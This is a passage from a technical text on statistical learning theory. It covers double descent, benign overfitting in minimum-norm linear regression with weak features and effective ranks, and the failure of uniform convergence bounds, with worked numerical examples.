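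The last column shows the effect of replacing D² with the full squared length of the new input, which makes the bound much looser near the threshold. With 110 features, the product of the full squared length and the expected norm increase is about 167σ², almost 14 times the actual loss. The factor exceeds 11 because averaging 1/D² gives more weight to short distances. With 1,000 features, the replacement raises the bound by only about a tenth.

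The averaged form of the bound is uninformative whenever p > n. With no noise and R² = p, which is nearly right for long Gaussian vectors, the bound is p‖w‖²/n, which is more than ‖w‖², the loss from always predicting zero. Here the bound explains the peak only when it uses the exact distances.

The same calculation shows that more data can increase the error. With 110 features, going from 50 examples to 100 raises the noise term from 0.85σ² to 11.1σ². The average D² falls from 60 to 10, but the norm increase from noise grows from 0.03σ² to 1.5σ². With 200 examples, the model can no longer fit them all exactly, and the noise term drops to 1.24σ².

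### Does the peak depend on Gaussian features?

Hastie and colleagues find the same limiting loss, as n and p grow in proportion, for any independent features with variance 1 and finite moments up to slightly beyond the fourth. Independence is still a strong assumption. For example, 1,000 features computed from 10 inputs cannot be independent.

*On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression* (Holzmüller, 2020) gives a lower bound that does not assume Gaussian features. For p of at least n, the noise term of the minimum-norm fit is at least σ² n/(p + 1 − n), provided the features have finite second moments, no feature is a linear combination of the others, and X almost surely has full rank. With 100 examples, the bound is 100σ² at p = 100 and 9.1σ² at p = 110, where Gaussian features give 11.1σ². The theorem covers polynomial features, random waves, and the outputs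 of random deep networks with smooth activation functions. Better features therefore cannot remove the peak, although features of unequal strength can greatly reduce the missed signal.

A penalty can remove the peak in error at p = n, because a penalised model need not fit the noise exactly. Hastie and colleagues show that when features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, ridge regression with the best penalty has lower expected excess loss than the minimum-norm fit at every ratio of p to n. Suppose ‖w‖² = 4σ² and the sample is large. At p = n, the expected excess loss is about 1.6σ² with the best penalty and infinite for the minimum-norm fit. At p = 2n, it is about 2.6σ² with the best penalty and 3σ² for the minimum-norm fit.

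### When extra features pay

Away from the peak, the minimum-norm fit may still be worse than always predicting zero, which has an excess loss of ‖w‖². Hastie and colleagues compare the two using the ratio S = ‖w‖²/σ². If S is at most 1, the minimum-norm fit is worse for every p above n. If S is larger, it is better only when p/n exceeds S/(S − 1), and its excess loss is lowest at p/n = √S/(√S − 1). For S = 4, it is better only with more than 1.33 features per example. Its lowest excess loss, at 2 features per example, is 3σ², compared with 4σ² for predicting zero.

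This comparison keeps ‖w‖² fixed while p changes, so each p has a different true function. Belkin and colleagues also keep the function fixed and let the learner use only some of its features. Features that the learner leaves out act like additional noise. In their example the true function has 100 features, ‖w‖² is 1, σ² is 0.04, and the learner has 40 examples. If it picks its features at random, their formula gives these expected losses, including σ²:

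| Features used | 0 | 20 | 38 | 42 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1.04 | 1.72 | 25.7 | 25.4 | 1.57 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

When the learner doesn't know which features matter, the loss is lowest if it uses every feature and fits the data exactly. If instead the squared coefficients fall in proportion to 1/j² and the learner adds the features in that order, the loss is lowest with 14 features, where it is 0.12 and the fit is not exact.

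### Double descent and the objection about counting parameters

Physicists and statisticians described peaks of this kind in simple models from 1989 on. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) credits Manfred Opper with an early account. The subject became widely known in 2019, when Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal named the pattern "double descent". As parameters are added, the loss on new data falls, peaks near the point where the model can just fit its training data, and then falls again. They reported this pattern for random features, decision trees and neural networks, and argued that the textbook U-shaped curve was only its first half.

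Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, object that the horizontal axis in these plots combines two ways of adding parameters. In the tree experiment, the experimenters first add leaves to a single tree until it can grow no further, then average more and more trees. When Curth and colleagues varied only the number of leaves, the loss followed a U or fell steadily, and when they varied only the number of trees, it never rose. They could move or remove the peak by starting to add trees earlier.

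The objection is harder to make for linear regression, which seems to have only one way to add parameters. Curth and colleagues prove that a minimum-norm fit with more features than training examples (p > n) makes the same predictions as ordinary least squares with n coefficients, applied to n directions computed from the training inputs alone. Adding features beyond n therefore changes the directions but not the number of coefficients fitted to the labels. If the learner keeps fewer than n directions and then adds features, the second descent starts earlier. Alternating between adding directions and adding features produces several peaks in test error.

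Curth and colleagues then replace the raw parameter count with an effective one. It is n times the average of Σ sᵢ² over the inputs of interest, where sᵢ is the weight that a prediction gives to the label yᵢ. On training inputs, an exact fit always has n effective parameters. On new inputs in the Gaussian model, the number is n²/(p − n − 1). With 100 examples, it is about 1,100 at p = 110 and 11 at p = 1,000. The second value is about the same as for least squares with 10 features. The losses in their experiments form U-shaped curves again when plotted against this number.

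Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, reply that such a measure is tied to the loss, so it can never show double descent. The Gaussian formula supports this for the noise term, which is exactly the effective number of parameters multiplied by σ²/n. Allerbo and Schön make the same criticism of a measure by Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*.

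Allerbo and Schön's measure does not use the labels. It is 1 minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the feature vectors of two inputs. For p independent Gaussian features this is 1 − 1/p, which rises with every added feature, so the second descent in linear regression remains. When they repeated the 2019 experiments, it also remained for random waves and forests. It disappeared for neural networks and for boosting, a method that adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. In one network experiment, the second descent began exactly where the 2019 paper had changed how it initialised the weights.

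The reply does not affect the argument about two axes, which needs no measure of complexity. But that argument does not show that the peak at p = n is an artefact of plotting. Curth and colleagues had to fit fewer directions than there are examples to move the peak, and a learner that does this does not fit noisy labels exactly. By Holzmüller's theorem, the noise term for the exact minimum-norm fit is at least nσ² when p = n, whatever the horizontal axis measures.

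Few large models show the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the peak is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size, and suggests that early stopping and similar safeguards may prevent it.

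## Linear regression with many weak features

When all features have the same variance, adding more of them reduces the error that label noise causes in the minimum-norm interpolator, but the interpolator also captures less of the signal. Unequal variances can avoid this trade-off. If a few high-variance features carry the signal and very many others have tiny variances, the interpolator can fit every noisy label exactly and still predict almost as well as the true rule.

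### How weak features absorb label noise

*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) studies a simple model in which each input has d signal features with variance 1 and N weak features with variance λ/N each, so the total variance of the weak features is λ. The label is w·x + ε, where x contains only the signal features and ε is label noise with variance σ². The learner does not know which features are weak.

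Suppose there is one signal feature, which equals 1 in every input and has a true weight of 1. The noise is +1 or −1, and the first four labels are 2, 0, 2 and 0. If λ is 1 and N is very large, the weak features of each input form a vector with squared length very close to 1, and these weak vectors are almost perpendicular for any two inputs. The inner product of an input with itself is therefore about 2, and with any other input about 1.

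The minimum-norm interpolator is a weighted sum of the four training inputs. Its prediction at a training input equals the sum of all four weights plus that input's own weight. The weights that reproduce the labels are 1.2, −0.8, 1.2 and −0.8, which add up to 0.8. The signal feature therefore has coefficient 0.8, and the weak features add the remaining 1.2 or −0.8 at each training input. At a new input, the weak vector is perpendicular to those of all four training inputs, so the weak features contribute nothing and the prediction is 0.8.

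Ridge regression on the signal feature alone, with penalty 1, gives the same coefficient. It minimises Σ(yᵢ − b)² + b², which gives b = Σyᵢ/(4 + 1) = 0.8. With 10,000 labels, half of them 2 and half 0, the coefficient would be 10,000/10,001. The interpolating fit would still match every training label, but at new inputs it would predict about 0.9999, close to the true mean of 1.

The general argument has the same steps. Let the matrix S hold the signal features of the n training inputs and V the weak ones, with one row per input. Then XXᵀ = SSᵀ + VVᵀ, and as N grows with n fixed, VVᵀ tends to λI, where I is the identity matrix. Let

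a = (SSᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

The formula for the minimum-norm interpolator gives signal coefficients Sᵀa, which is the ridge solution with penalty λ. At the training inputs, the signal features contribute SSᵀa to the predictions, and the weak features contribute the remainder, y − SSᵀa = VVᵀa = λa. At a new input with weak features v, the weak features contribute (Vv)ᵀa, which tends to zero because v is nearly perpendicular to every row of V.

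The out-of-sample loss is therefore the loss of ridge regression on the signal features. Zhou and colleagues prove that this loss tends to σ², the lowest possible value, if λ/n tends to zero as the sample grows. The total variance λ must stay fixed while N increases. If λ grew without limit, the penalty would too, and the fit would predict zero everywhere. If λ shrank to zero, the norm of the fit would diverge.

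With a finite number N of weak features, the noise still adds to the loss at a new input. The weak coefficients have a squared norm of about nσ²/λ, and each weak feature has variance λ/N, so the added loss is about σ²n/N. With 10,000 examples and a million weak features, this is 0.01σ². No exact fit can do much better. Zhou and colleagues show that for Gaussian features, the smallest expected excess loss of any exact fit is σ²n/(p − n − 1), whatever the variances of the p features. The previous section gave the same formula for features of equal variance.

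### Testing the averaged form of the bound

In this model we can compute the norm in advance, which lets us test the averaged form of the sample-dependent bound, R²E‖f̂ₙ₊₁‖²/n. For this calculation, which is our own, we assume infinitely many weak features, so that the weak part of every input has squared length λ. We also assume that the signal part has squared length at most 1, that w has norm 1, and that σ² = 1. The largest squared norm of an input is then R² = 1 + λ.

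The squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolator is yᵀ(SSᵀ + λI)⁻¹y. No eigenvalue of the inverse matrix exceeds 1/λ, so the noise contributes at most nσ²/λ on average. The signal contributes at most ‖w‖². When λ and d are much smaller than n, the squared norm is close to the sum of these limits, and the bound is approximately

(1 + λ)(1 + n/λ)/n = 1 + 1/λ + (1 + λ)/n.

The bound is smallest at λ = √n. For n = 10,000, this gives λ = 100 and a bound of 1.02, compared with an optimum of 1. With λ = 1, the bound is 2.

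To compare the bound with actual losses, suppose there is one signal feature, equal to 1 or −1. Ridge regression with penalty λ on j examples then has an expected excess loss of (λ² + j)/(j + λ)². The table uses this formula for up to 10,000 examples.

| Weak variance λ | Averaged form of the bound | Average loss over sizes 1 to 10,000 | Loss at size 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.0009 | 1.0001 |
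| 10 | 1.10 | 1.0015 | 1.0001 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.010 | 1.0002 |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.008 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 |

At λ = 1 the learner is nearly optimal, but the bound is twice the loss because it uses R² instead of the true squared distance D². After j examples,

D² = λ + λ/(j + λ).

With λ = 1 and 10,000 examples, D² is 1.0001, because the old data have almost completely determined the signal coefficient and only the weak part of the new input is unfamiliar. R² is 2 because it also includes the signal part. Adding one more example raises the expected squared norm by very nearly σ²/λ. Multiplying this increase by D² gives about σ², the correct loss, and repeating this at every sample size gives exactly the average in the third column.

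The large value at λ = 10,000 has a different cause. The penalty equals the sample size, so the fit shrinks the signal coefficient to half its true value, and ‖w‖² overstates the signal's contribution to the norm. With the exact expected norm, the averaged form gives 1.50, which matches the average loss.

The sample-dependent bound is more informative here than in the general case of a single new label, where the increase in squared norm was just the squared error divided by D². In this model, we can calculate the increase from the variances of the noise and the weak features, before looking at any prediction error. Fitting one more noisy label increases the squared norm by σ²/λ because each new input adds a new direction of squared length λ that can be used to fit the error.

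The bound for a whole test sample loosens as that sample grows. With m new inputs, D² is λ/m + λ/(n + λ) and the norm increase is about mσ²/λ, so the bound is approximately σ²(1 + m/(n + λ)). For n = 10,000 and λ = 1, the bound is 1.1σ² for a thousand new inputs and 2σ² for ten thousand, while the actual loss is about σ² in both cases. Adding the new inputs one at a time, as we did for unequal measurements, removes the excess.

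### Effective ranks

Real data rarely divide neatly into strong and weak features. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, find which patterns of variance make exact fitting harmless. Let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix, which are the variances of the input along perpendicular directions. Their result uses the effective rank r_k that we met in kernel regression (the sum of the variances after the k-th, divided by the largest of them) and a second effective rank:

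R_k = (Σ_{i>k} μᵢ)²/(Σ_{i>k} μᵢ²).

If the remaining N directions have equal variance, both ranks equal N. If a few of them account for most of the variance, both ranks are much smaller than N. R_k always lies between r_k and r_k².

The theorem sets the cut-off k* at the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. Apart from constant factors, the noise then contributes

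σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

to the excess loss. We can derive both terms from the weak-feature model. The directions after the cut-off act together like a ridge penalty λ equal to their total variance. Each of the k* strong directions has a coefficient that the fit estimates from n noisy labels, which costs about σ²/n, as in ordinary least squares. A weak direction with variance μᵢ gets a coefficient with variance of about nμᵢσ²/λ², which adds nμᵢ²σ²/λ² to the loss at a new input. The sum over all weak directions is nσ²/R_{k*}.

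The condition r_k ≥ bn ensures that the weak directions act like a penalty. Bartlett and colleagues prove that when it holds, all eigenvalues of the weak part of XXᵀ are, with high probability, within a constant factor of the total weak variance. Otherwise a few weak directions could dominate, and the fit would store much of the noise in them.

The theorem gives matching upper and lower bounds on the noise term. It assumes that the inputs are linear combinations of independent variables without heavy tails, and the constants depend only on those tails. If k* exceeds a certain fraction of n, or does not exist, the expected excess loss is at least a fixed fraction of σ². Otherwise, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess loss is at most a constant times

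‖w‖² μ₁ max{√(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(ln(1/δ)/n)} + ln(1/δ) σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}),

for Gaussian noise and δ not exponentially small in n. The term with ‖w‖² limits the loss from missed signal.

Overfitting is therefore benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all tend to zero. For the weak-feature model, where r₀ is d + λ, this means that the total variance and the number of signal features must be much smaller than n, and the number of weak features much larger than n. With 10 signal features, a million weak ones, λ = 100 and n = 10,000, the noise term is 0.001σ² + 0.01σ².

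The bound on missed signal is much looser. In this example √(r₀/n) is about 0.1, while the signal error from the ridge penalty is only (λ/(n + λ))² of ‖w‖², or about 0.0001. *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (2020) gives new bounds on the missed signal and extends the analysis to every level of ridge penalty. An explicit penalty plays the same role as the weak features. In *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025), which analyses classification, the penalty is added to the sum Σ_{i>k} μᵢ in the effective rank.

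### One spectrum that meets the conditions and one that does not

The list of variances μ₁, μ₂, … is the spectrum of the data. The table applies the theorem to two infinite spectra, approximating sums by integrals and omitting constant factors.

| Variance μᵢ | Total after the k-th | r_k | R_k | k* | Noise term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(i ln²(i + 1)) | 1/ln k | k ln k | k ln² k | n/ln n | σ²/ln n |
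| 1/i² | 1/k | k | k | n | σ² |

The spectrum 1/(i ln²(i + 1)) meets all three conditions, but the noise term falls so slowly that halving it requires squaring the sample size, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. For 1/i², the cut-off k* is proportional to n, so the noise term never falls. This agrees with Mallinar and colleagues, who classify overfitting for such a spectrum as tempered.

Bartlett and colleagues prove that among infinite spectra of the form i^(−α) ln^(−β)(i + 1), overfitting is benign only for α = 1 and β > 1. So the sum of the variances must be barely finite, as with kernels. They conclude that benign overfitting is unusual in a fixed infinite-dimensional space.

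Benign overfitting is far more common when the number of features is finite but much larger than the sample. Suppose the variances fall as e⁻ⁱ, so a handful of directions contain almost all the variance, and then add independent random variation with variance 0.0001 to each of 100,000 features, for a total added variance of 10. With 1,000 examples and b = 1, k* is 4, and the noise term is 0.004σ² + 0.01σ². In general, Bartlett and colleagues show that adding variation in this way makes overfitting benign if there are many more features than examples and the total added variance is small compared with n, but not exponentially small. If it were exponentially small, the number of directions above the cut-off would be proportional to n.

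### Sensitivity to the spectrum

Effective ranks describe a covariance matrix that we rarely know exactly. Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, show that a very small change in the matrix can make benign overfitting harmful. They use a standard approximation that is accurate for Gaussian features and some others. First we find the number κ for which

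Σ μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ) = n.

Each fraction is close to 1 if the fit learns the direction almost completely and close to 0 if it barely learns it. If Q is the sum of the squared fractions, the excess loss from noise is σ²Q/(n − Q).

A simple example has the same limiting loss as theirs. Let n be 10,000, with one signal feature of variance 1 and a very large number of weak features with total variance 1. The weak features have tiny fractions, so Q is about 1 and the excess loss is 0.0001σ². Now add 10,000 features of variance 0.0001 each. The equation gives κ = 0.00016, so each added feature has a fraction of 0.38, and the squares sum to about 1,460. The excess loss rises to 0.17σ². If n grows and we add n features of variance 1/n each, the excess loss stays at 0.17σ², although the variance of each added feature goes to zero.

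The added features do harm because their variance is close to κ, so they are strong enough to fit a substantial part of the noise and carry it into predictions at new inputs. Features far below κ are too weak to carry the noise into predictions, and features far above κ do little harm unless there are many of them. Imanov and colleagues prove that the influence of an eigenvalue falls exponentially with the distance between its logarithm and that of κ. Changing the covariance matrix in only k directions, by any amount, changes Q/n by at most 3k/n. With 10,000 examples, adding ten features therefore changes Q/n by at most 0.003, however large their variance.

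Whether overfitting is benign depends on how many directions have variances near κ, so the usual measures of error in a covariance matrix, such as the largest error in any direction, cannot show that it will be benign. This analysis uses only the spectrum, and Imanov and colleagues report one structured change to the data that no theory based on the spectrum alone can account for.

Combining two sources of data also changes the spectrum. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, consider two groups of Gaussian features that describe the same cases and may be correlated. If each group alone satisfies the effective-rank conditions, the combined features satisfy them too, whatever the correlation. But a particular regression problem can be benign without meeting the conditions, and combining two problems of this kind may not give a benign one. Liu and Xia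 construct two such problems whose excess losses each tend to zero, but the excess loss with the combined features does not.

### Is it ever necessary to fit the noise?

So far, exact fitting has been harmless at best. In *Memorize to Generalize*, Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022) ask when a learner must push its training error below the noise level to predict as well as possible. They let the number of features p and the number of examples n grow in proportion, with p > n. The features are independent with variance 1, and the true coefficient vector is random, with an expected squared length of 1.

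The best linear method is ridge regression with penalty pσ². When σ² is small, its training loss is about σ⁴/(1 − n/p), far below the noise variance σ². With twice as many features as examples and σ² = 0.01, the training loss is 0.00019, about a fiftieth of the noise variance. Any linear method with a higher training loss predicts worse than the best one, and once the training loss exceeds a constant times σ⁴, the extra loss on new data grows at least in proportion to the training loss. If the noise and the true coefficients are Gaussian, this holds for essentially every method, linear or not.

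The result explains why a learner with many useful features should not stop when its training loss reaches the noise level. The features outnumber the examples, so using them well naturally makes the training loss small. Even so, stopping early can raise the excess loss only modestly. In the same example, the excess loss is 0.5096 for the best ridge penalty, 0.5100 for the minimum-norm interpolator, and 0.521 for a ridge fit with a penalty so strong that its training loss equals σ². All three are about a half because each fit misses half of the signal.

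Cheng and colleagues extend the theorem to features of unequal variance, but the guarantee weakens as the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance grows. They note that it becomes vacuous for kernel regression. It is also vacuous for the weak-feature model, where low excess loss doesn't require fitting the noise. Suppose λ = 1, n = 10,000, w and σ² are both 1, and the one signal feature equals 1 or −1. An explicit ridge penalty of 99 raises the total penalty to 100 and the training loss to about 0.98, but the excess loss is only 0.0002, compared with 0.0001 for the interpolator.

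Sometimes the best predictor overshoots the training labels instead of interpolating them. If the weak features impose too strong a penalty, a negative explicit penalty can correct it, as Kobak and colleagues proved for data with one dominant direction. *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* reports consistent results. Suppose n and λ are both 100 and the other values are unchanged. The minimum-norm fit halves the signal coefficient, and its excess loss is 0.25. An explicit penalty of −99 reduces the total penalty to 1 and the excess loss to 0.01. At each training input, this fit overshoots the label by 99 times the part of the label that the signal feature leaves unexplained.

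Ranade and Sahai (2026) show in *The Fourth Quadrant* that overshooting the training labels can be unavoidable even without label noise. In their example, every input has a signal part with variance 100 and 50,000 other features with variance 1 that have no effect on the label. All training labels are 1, and always predicting zero gives a loss of 1. With 15 examples, the minimum-norm interpolator has an out-of-sample loss of 0.94, while the best weighted sum of the training inputs has a loss of 0.25. But this weighted sum predicts about 26 at the training inputs instead of 1. The interpolator needs about 500 examples to reach a loss of 0.25.

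This happens because each training input consists mostly of irrelevant features. A predictor formed by summing training inputs must be large to give the signal the correct coefficient, so it responds far too strongly to the irrelevant features in those inputs. New inputs have different irrelevant features, whose effects mostly cancel. One pass of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model on one example at a time, can find a good predictor of this kind if its step size is large. Linear predictors cannot avoid this excessive response to the training data, but Ranade and Sahai describe a nonlinear method that does.

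### Other norms and other data

Gradient descent favours solutions with a small sum of squared coefficients, but other training methods favour solutions that are small by other measures. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, is known in some settings to minimise the largest absolute coefficient. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, analyse the whole family of ℓ_p norms, where the ℓ_p norm of the coefficients bⱼ is the p-th root of Σ|bⱼ|^p. This is the usual length for p = 2, the sum of absolute values for p = 1, and the largest absolute value in the limit p → ∞.

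For p > 1, they prove that overfitting can be benign when the features are independent and have no heavy tails. Let q be the number for which 1/p + 1/q = 1, and suppose there are N weak features with variance v each. With a fixed number of signal features, and apart from logarithmic factors, the sufficient conditions are

vN^(2/q) ≪ n ≪ N^min(2/q, 1),

where ≪ means "much smaller than". For p = 2, this is the familiar requirement that the total weak variance vN be much smaller than n, and n much smaller than N. With 10,000 examples, N must be much larger than 10,000 for p = 2, much larger than a million for p = 1.5, and much larger than ten billion for p = 1.25.

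When p = ∞, N only needs to be much larger than 10,000, but the total variance of a million weak features must be well below 0.01, compared with 10,000 for p = 2. Many small coefficients barely raise the ℓ_∞ norm, so the fit can easily put part of the signal into the weak features unless their variance is tiny.

The proof depends on how large the weak coefficients must be to fit the errors left by the signal features. Barzilai and Shamir show that, for p > 1, the smallest possible ℓ_p norm of these coefficients is nearly proportional to the Euclidean length of the vector of errors. Minimising the overall norm therefore nearly minimises the sum of squared errors, as ordinary least squares on the signal features does.

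This proportionality can fail for p = 1. Suppose there are N = 1,000,000 weak features, and the model fits errors using the weighted sum of features with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. If the features are Gaussian, at least one is usually about √(2 ln N), or 5.3, standard deviations from zero at any given training input, so the model can correct a single large error with a small coefficient sum. If each feature takes only the values +s and −s, no feature is more than one standard deviation from zero, and correcting a single error requires a coefficient sum about five times as large. Errors spread evenly over many inputs require about the same coefficient sum in both cases.

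Earlier work proved that the minimum-ℓ₁ fit overfits benignly on Gaussian features, but those results depend on the Gaussian assumption. When each feature takes only two values, the fit no longer behaves like least squares. Barzilai and Shamir prove that, for suitable noise, its excess loss is then at least of order σ² ln n with constant probability, so it grows with the sample size.

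## Bounds that cover a whole class of models

The results on weak features all rely on an explicit formula for the minimum-norm interpolator, and most learning algorithms have no such formula. Learning theory usually handles these algorithms by bounding the loss of every model they might return. We can test this approach on the weak-feature model, where we already know the exact fit predicts well. The usual version fails there, but a version restricted to exact fits succeeds.

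### Uniform convergence and the norm ball

For a model w fixed in advance, the in-sample loss L_S(w) is an average of n independent losses, so it is usually close to the expected loss on new data, L(w). But a learner chooses its model after seeing the sample, and it may pick one whose in-sample loss is low by luck. Uniform convergence guards against this by covering a whole class of models at once. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

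|L(w) − L_S(w)| ≤ ε for every w in the class.

If the learner's model belongs to the class, its expected loss is at most its in-sample loss plus ε. A model that fits the data exactly has zero in-sample loss, so the bound is ε. The expected loss cannot be lower than the noise variance σ², so the bound can show that overfitting is benign only if ε approaches σ².

The theory gives no rule for choosing the class. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example with functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to themselves, in arithmetic modulo 19. Three observations, f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, fit the function f(x) = x, which belongs to the class of 361 straight lines. The same observations also fit a cubic from another class of 361 functions. At x = 0 the line predicts 0 and the cubic predicts 9, but a bound based on the size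 of the class is the same for both.

For linear models, the usual class is a norm ball, which contains every model with norm at most B. Its richness is measured by how well its models can match random signs sᵢ = ±1. The largest value of (1/n) Σ sᵢ w·xᵢ over the ball is B‖Σ sᵢxᵢ‖/n, and its average, the Rademacher complexity, is at most

√(B² E‖x‖²/n).

The earlier example has one signal feature equal to 1 or −1, a true coefficient of 1, noise of +1 or −1, and infinitely many weak features with total variance λ. With 10,000 examples and λ = 100, the minimum-norm interpolator has a squared norm of about 101, and every input has squared length 101, so the complexity is about 1.01. The bound on the squared loss is this complexity multiplied by 4(Q + T), where Q and T are upper limits on the sizes of predictions and labels. Labels can be as large as 2, so the bound is above 8, while the actual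 loss is about 1. Zhou and colleagues point out that with Gaussian noise, the largest label keeps growing with the sample size, and so does the bound.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that bounds for neural networks can also grow with sample size. They trained five-layer networks on images of handwritten digits, one image at a time, until the networks classified 99% of the images correctly by a fixed margin. With ten times more data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but two well-known norm-based bounds grew by a factor of about 4.8 because the norms in them grew. This problem was less severe when each training step used more images.

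A sharper calculation cannot fix the bound over the norm ball. Zhou and colleagues prove that the largest gap between expected and in-sample loss, over all models with norm at most that of the minimum-norm interpolator, diverges as the sample grows. We can construct a model with a large gap in the example with λ = 100. Its signal feature has coefficient 7, and its coefficients on the weak features form a vector of length 7 that points opposite to Σ xᵢ,₁vᵢ, where xᵢ,₁ is the signal feature of example i and vᵢ holds its weak features. The squared norm is 98, so the model is inside the ball. On the training inputs, the weak part lowers the effective coefficient from 7 to 6.3, and the loss is 5.3² + 1, or about 29. On new inputs, the weak part contributes nothing and the loss is 6² + 1 = 37, so the gap is about 8. With a million examples, the same construction, scaled up to the larger ball, gives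 a gap of about 96.

In this example, the loss is larger on new data than on the training data, which is the harmful direction. Zhou and colleagues expect the gap to diverge in this direction too, though they do not prove it. But an interpolating learner would not return this model, because its training loss is 29 rather than zero.

### Reversing the weak features

We can shrink the class by leaving out models that the learner never returns. Nagarajan and Kolter shrink it as far as possible. They choose a set of typical samples with total probability at least 1 − δ and keep only the models that the algorithm returns on those samples. Any uniform convergence bound for the algorithm must be at least as large as the largest gap between the test error of one of these models and its error on one of these samples.

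In their linear example, the labels are +1 or −1. Each input has a signal part 2yu, where u is a fixed vector with squared length 1/n, and D noise features with variance 32/D each. The learner takes one gradient step from zero, which gives w = Σ yᵢxᵢ. We can calculate y(w·x), which is positive when the model classifies x correctly:

| Input | From the signal | From the noise features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
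| Training input | 4 | about 32 | 36 |
| New input | 4 | about 0 | 4 |
| Training input with its noise features reversed | 4 | about −32 | −28 |

A training input's noise features are part of w, so they contribute their squared length, 32. If D is a thousand times the sample size, the noise contribution at a new input has a standard deviation of about 1, and the model misclassifies fewer than one new input in 20,000. But it misclassifies every training input whose noise features we reverse.

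The noise features are symmetric around zero, so reversing the noise in a sample doesn't change its probability. The set of typical samples has probability above one half, and so does the set of their reversals, so the two sets overlap and some typical sample has a typical reversal. A model trained on one sample in this pair misclassifies every example in the other, although its error on new data is tiny. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that if the test error is at most ε, even the tightest uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε. Because no error rate can exceed 1, such a bound is almost uninformative when ε is small.

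They found the same behaviour in a neural network trained on data with no separate noise features. The two classes were points on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label, which gave a sample with the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified every moved point, even with 60,000 training points, while its error on random test points fell as the training set grew.

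Zhou and colleagues apply the idea to regression with noisy labels. Suppose the signal feature is always 1, λ is 1, and half of the sample's many labels are 2 and half are 0. The minimum-norm interpolator has a signal coefficient close to 1, and its weak features add 1 or −1 to match each label. If we reverse the weak features, the model predicts about 0 where the label is 2 and about 2 where it is 0. Its loss on the reversed sample is 4, or 4σ², and its expected loss on new data is σ², so the gap is 3σ². This is three times what a proof of benign overfitting can allow, and more data do not reduce it. The result holds for every interpolating learner whose expected loss tends to σ² and whose signal coefficients stay the same when we reverse the weak features, including the one that minimises the sum of absolute coefficients.

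The bound fails in these counterexamples because the model does well on new data but badly on one unusual sample, so its loss on that sample overestimates its true loss. A bound on L(w) − L_S(w) alone would not have this problem. Zhou and colleagues note that such a bound always exists for the typical outputs of a learner we know to be good, so Nagarajan and Kolter's argument cannot rule out one-sided bounds. But a bound that assumes the learner is good does not explain why it is good, and the existing proofs bound the gap in both directions anyway.

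Negrea and colleagues avoid the obstacle by analysing a substitute model. In the example, the substitute keeps the signal coefficient and drops the weak part of the fit. It has only one coefficient, so ordinary uniform convergence applies to it. Its training loss is close to σ², so its expected loss is too. The weak part changes new predictions very little, so the full fit also predicts well. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) object in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* that this argument does not show that a small norm is the reason, or how well other exact fits with small norms will predict.

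### Considering only exact fits

Every bad model in the norm ball above had a large training loss. Zhou and colleagues therefore consider the largest expected loss among models that have norm at most B and fit the training data exactly. Vapnik and Valiant used this kind of guarantee in the 1980s for data without noise. For noisy data, the constants must be very accurate. Srebro and colleagues proved a general bound proportional to B²R²/n, where R is the length of the longest input. Explaining benign overfitting requires a constant of 1, but the proven constant is over 100 million at n = 10,000.

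Zhou and colleagues define the restricted eigenvalue as

κ = max { wᵀΣw : ‖w‖ = 1 and Xw = 0 },

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, or more precisely the matrix of their average products E[xxᵀ]. This is the squared dissimilarity D² with the new sample replaced by the whole distribution. If the new sample grows without limit, the average of ⟨u′ⱼ, h⟩² in the definition of D² becomes E(x·h)² = hᵀΣh. For the weak-feature example with n training inputs and m new ones, D² was λ/m + λ/(n + λ). As m grows, this tends to κ = λ/(n + λ).

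The loss of the worst exact fit with norm at most B follows almost as before. Write any exact fit as ŵ + h, where ŵ is the minimum-norm interpolator and Xh = 0. By Pythagoras, ‖h‖² is at most B² − ‖ŵ‖². Adding h changes the predictions on new data by x·h, whose mean square is at most κ‖h‖². Zhou and colleagues obtain

largest loss = L(ŵ) + κ(B² − ‖ŵ‖²) + r,

where r is at least zero and at most 2√((L(ŵ) − σ²) κ(B² − ‖ŵ‖²)). The remainder r arises because the change in the predictions can reinforce errors that ŵ already makes.

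With n = 10,000 and λ = 100, κ is about 0.0099. If we allow fits whose norm is up to 10% larger than that of ŵ, the squared norm may rise by about 21, and the worst loss is about 1.21σ², with r at most 0.013. In general, if B is α times the norm of ŵ, the worst loss tends to α²σ². Practical training methods seldom find the exact minimum, but a method that finds an exact fit with nearly the smallest norm therefore still predicts nearly as well as possible.

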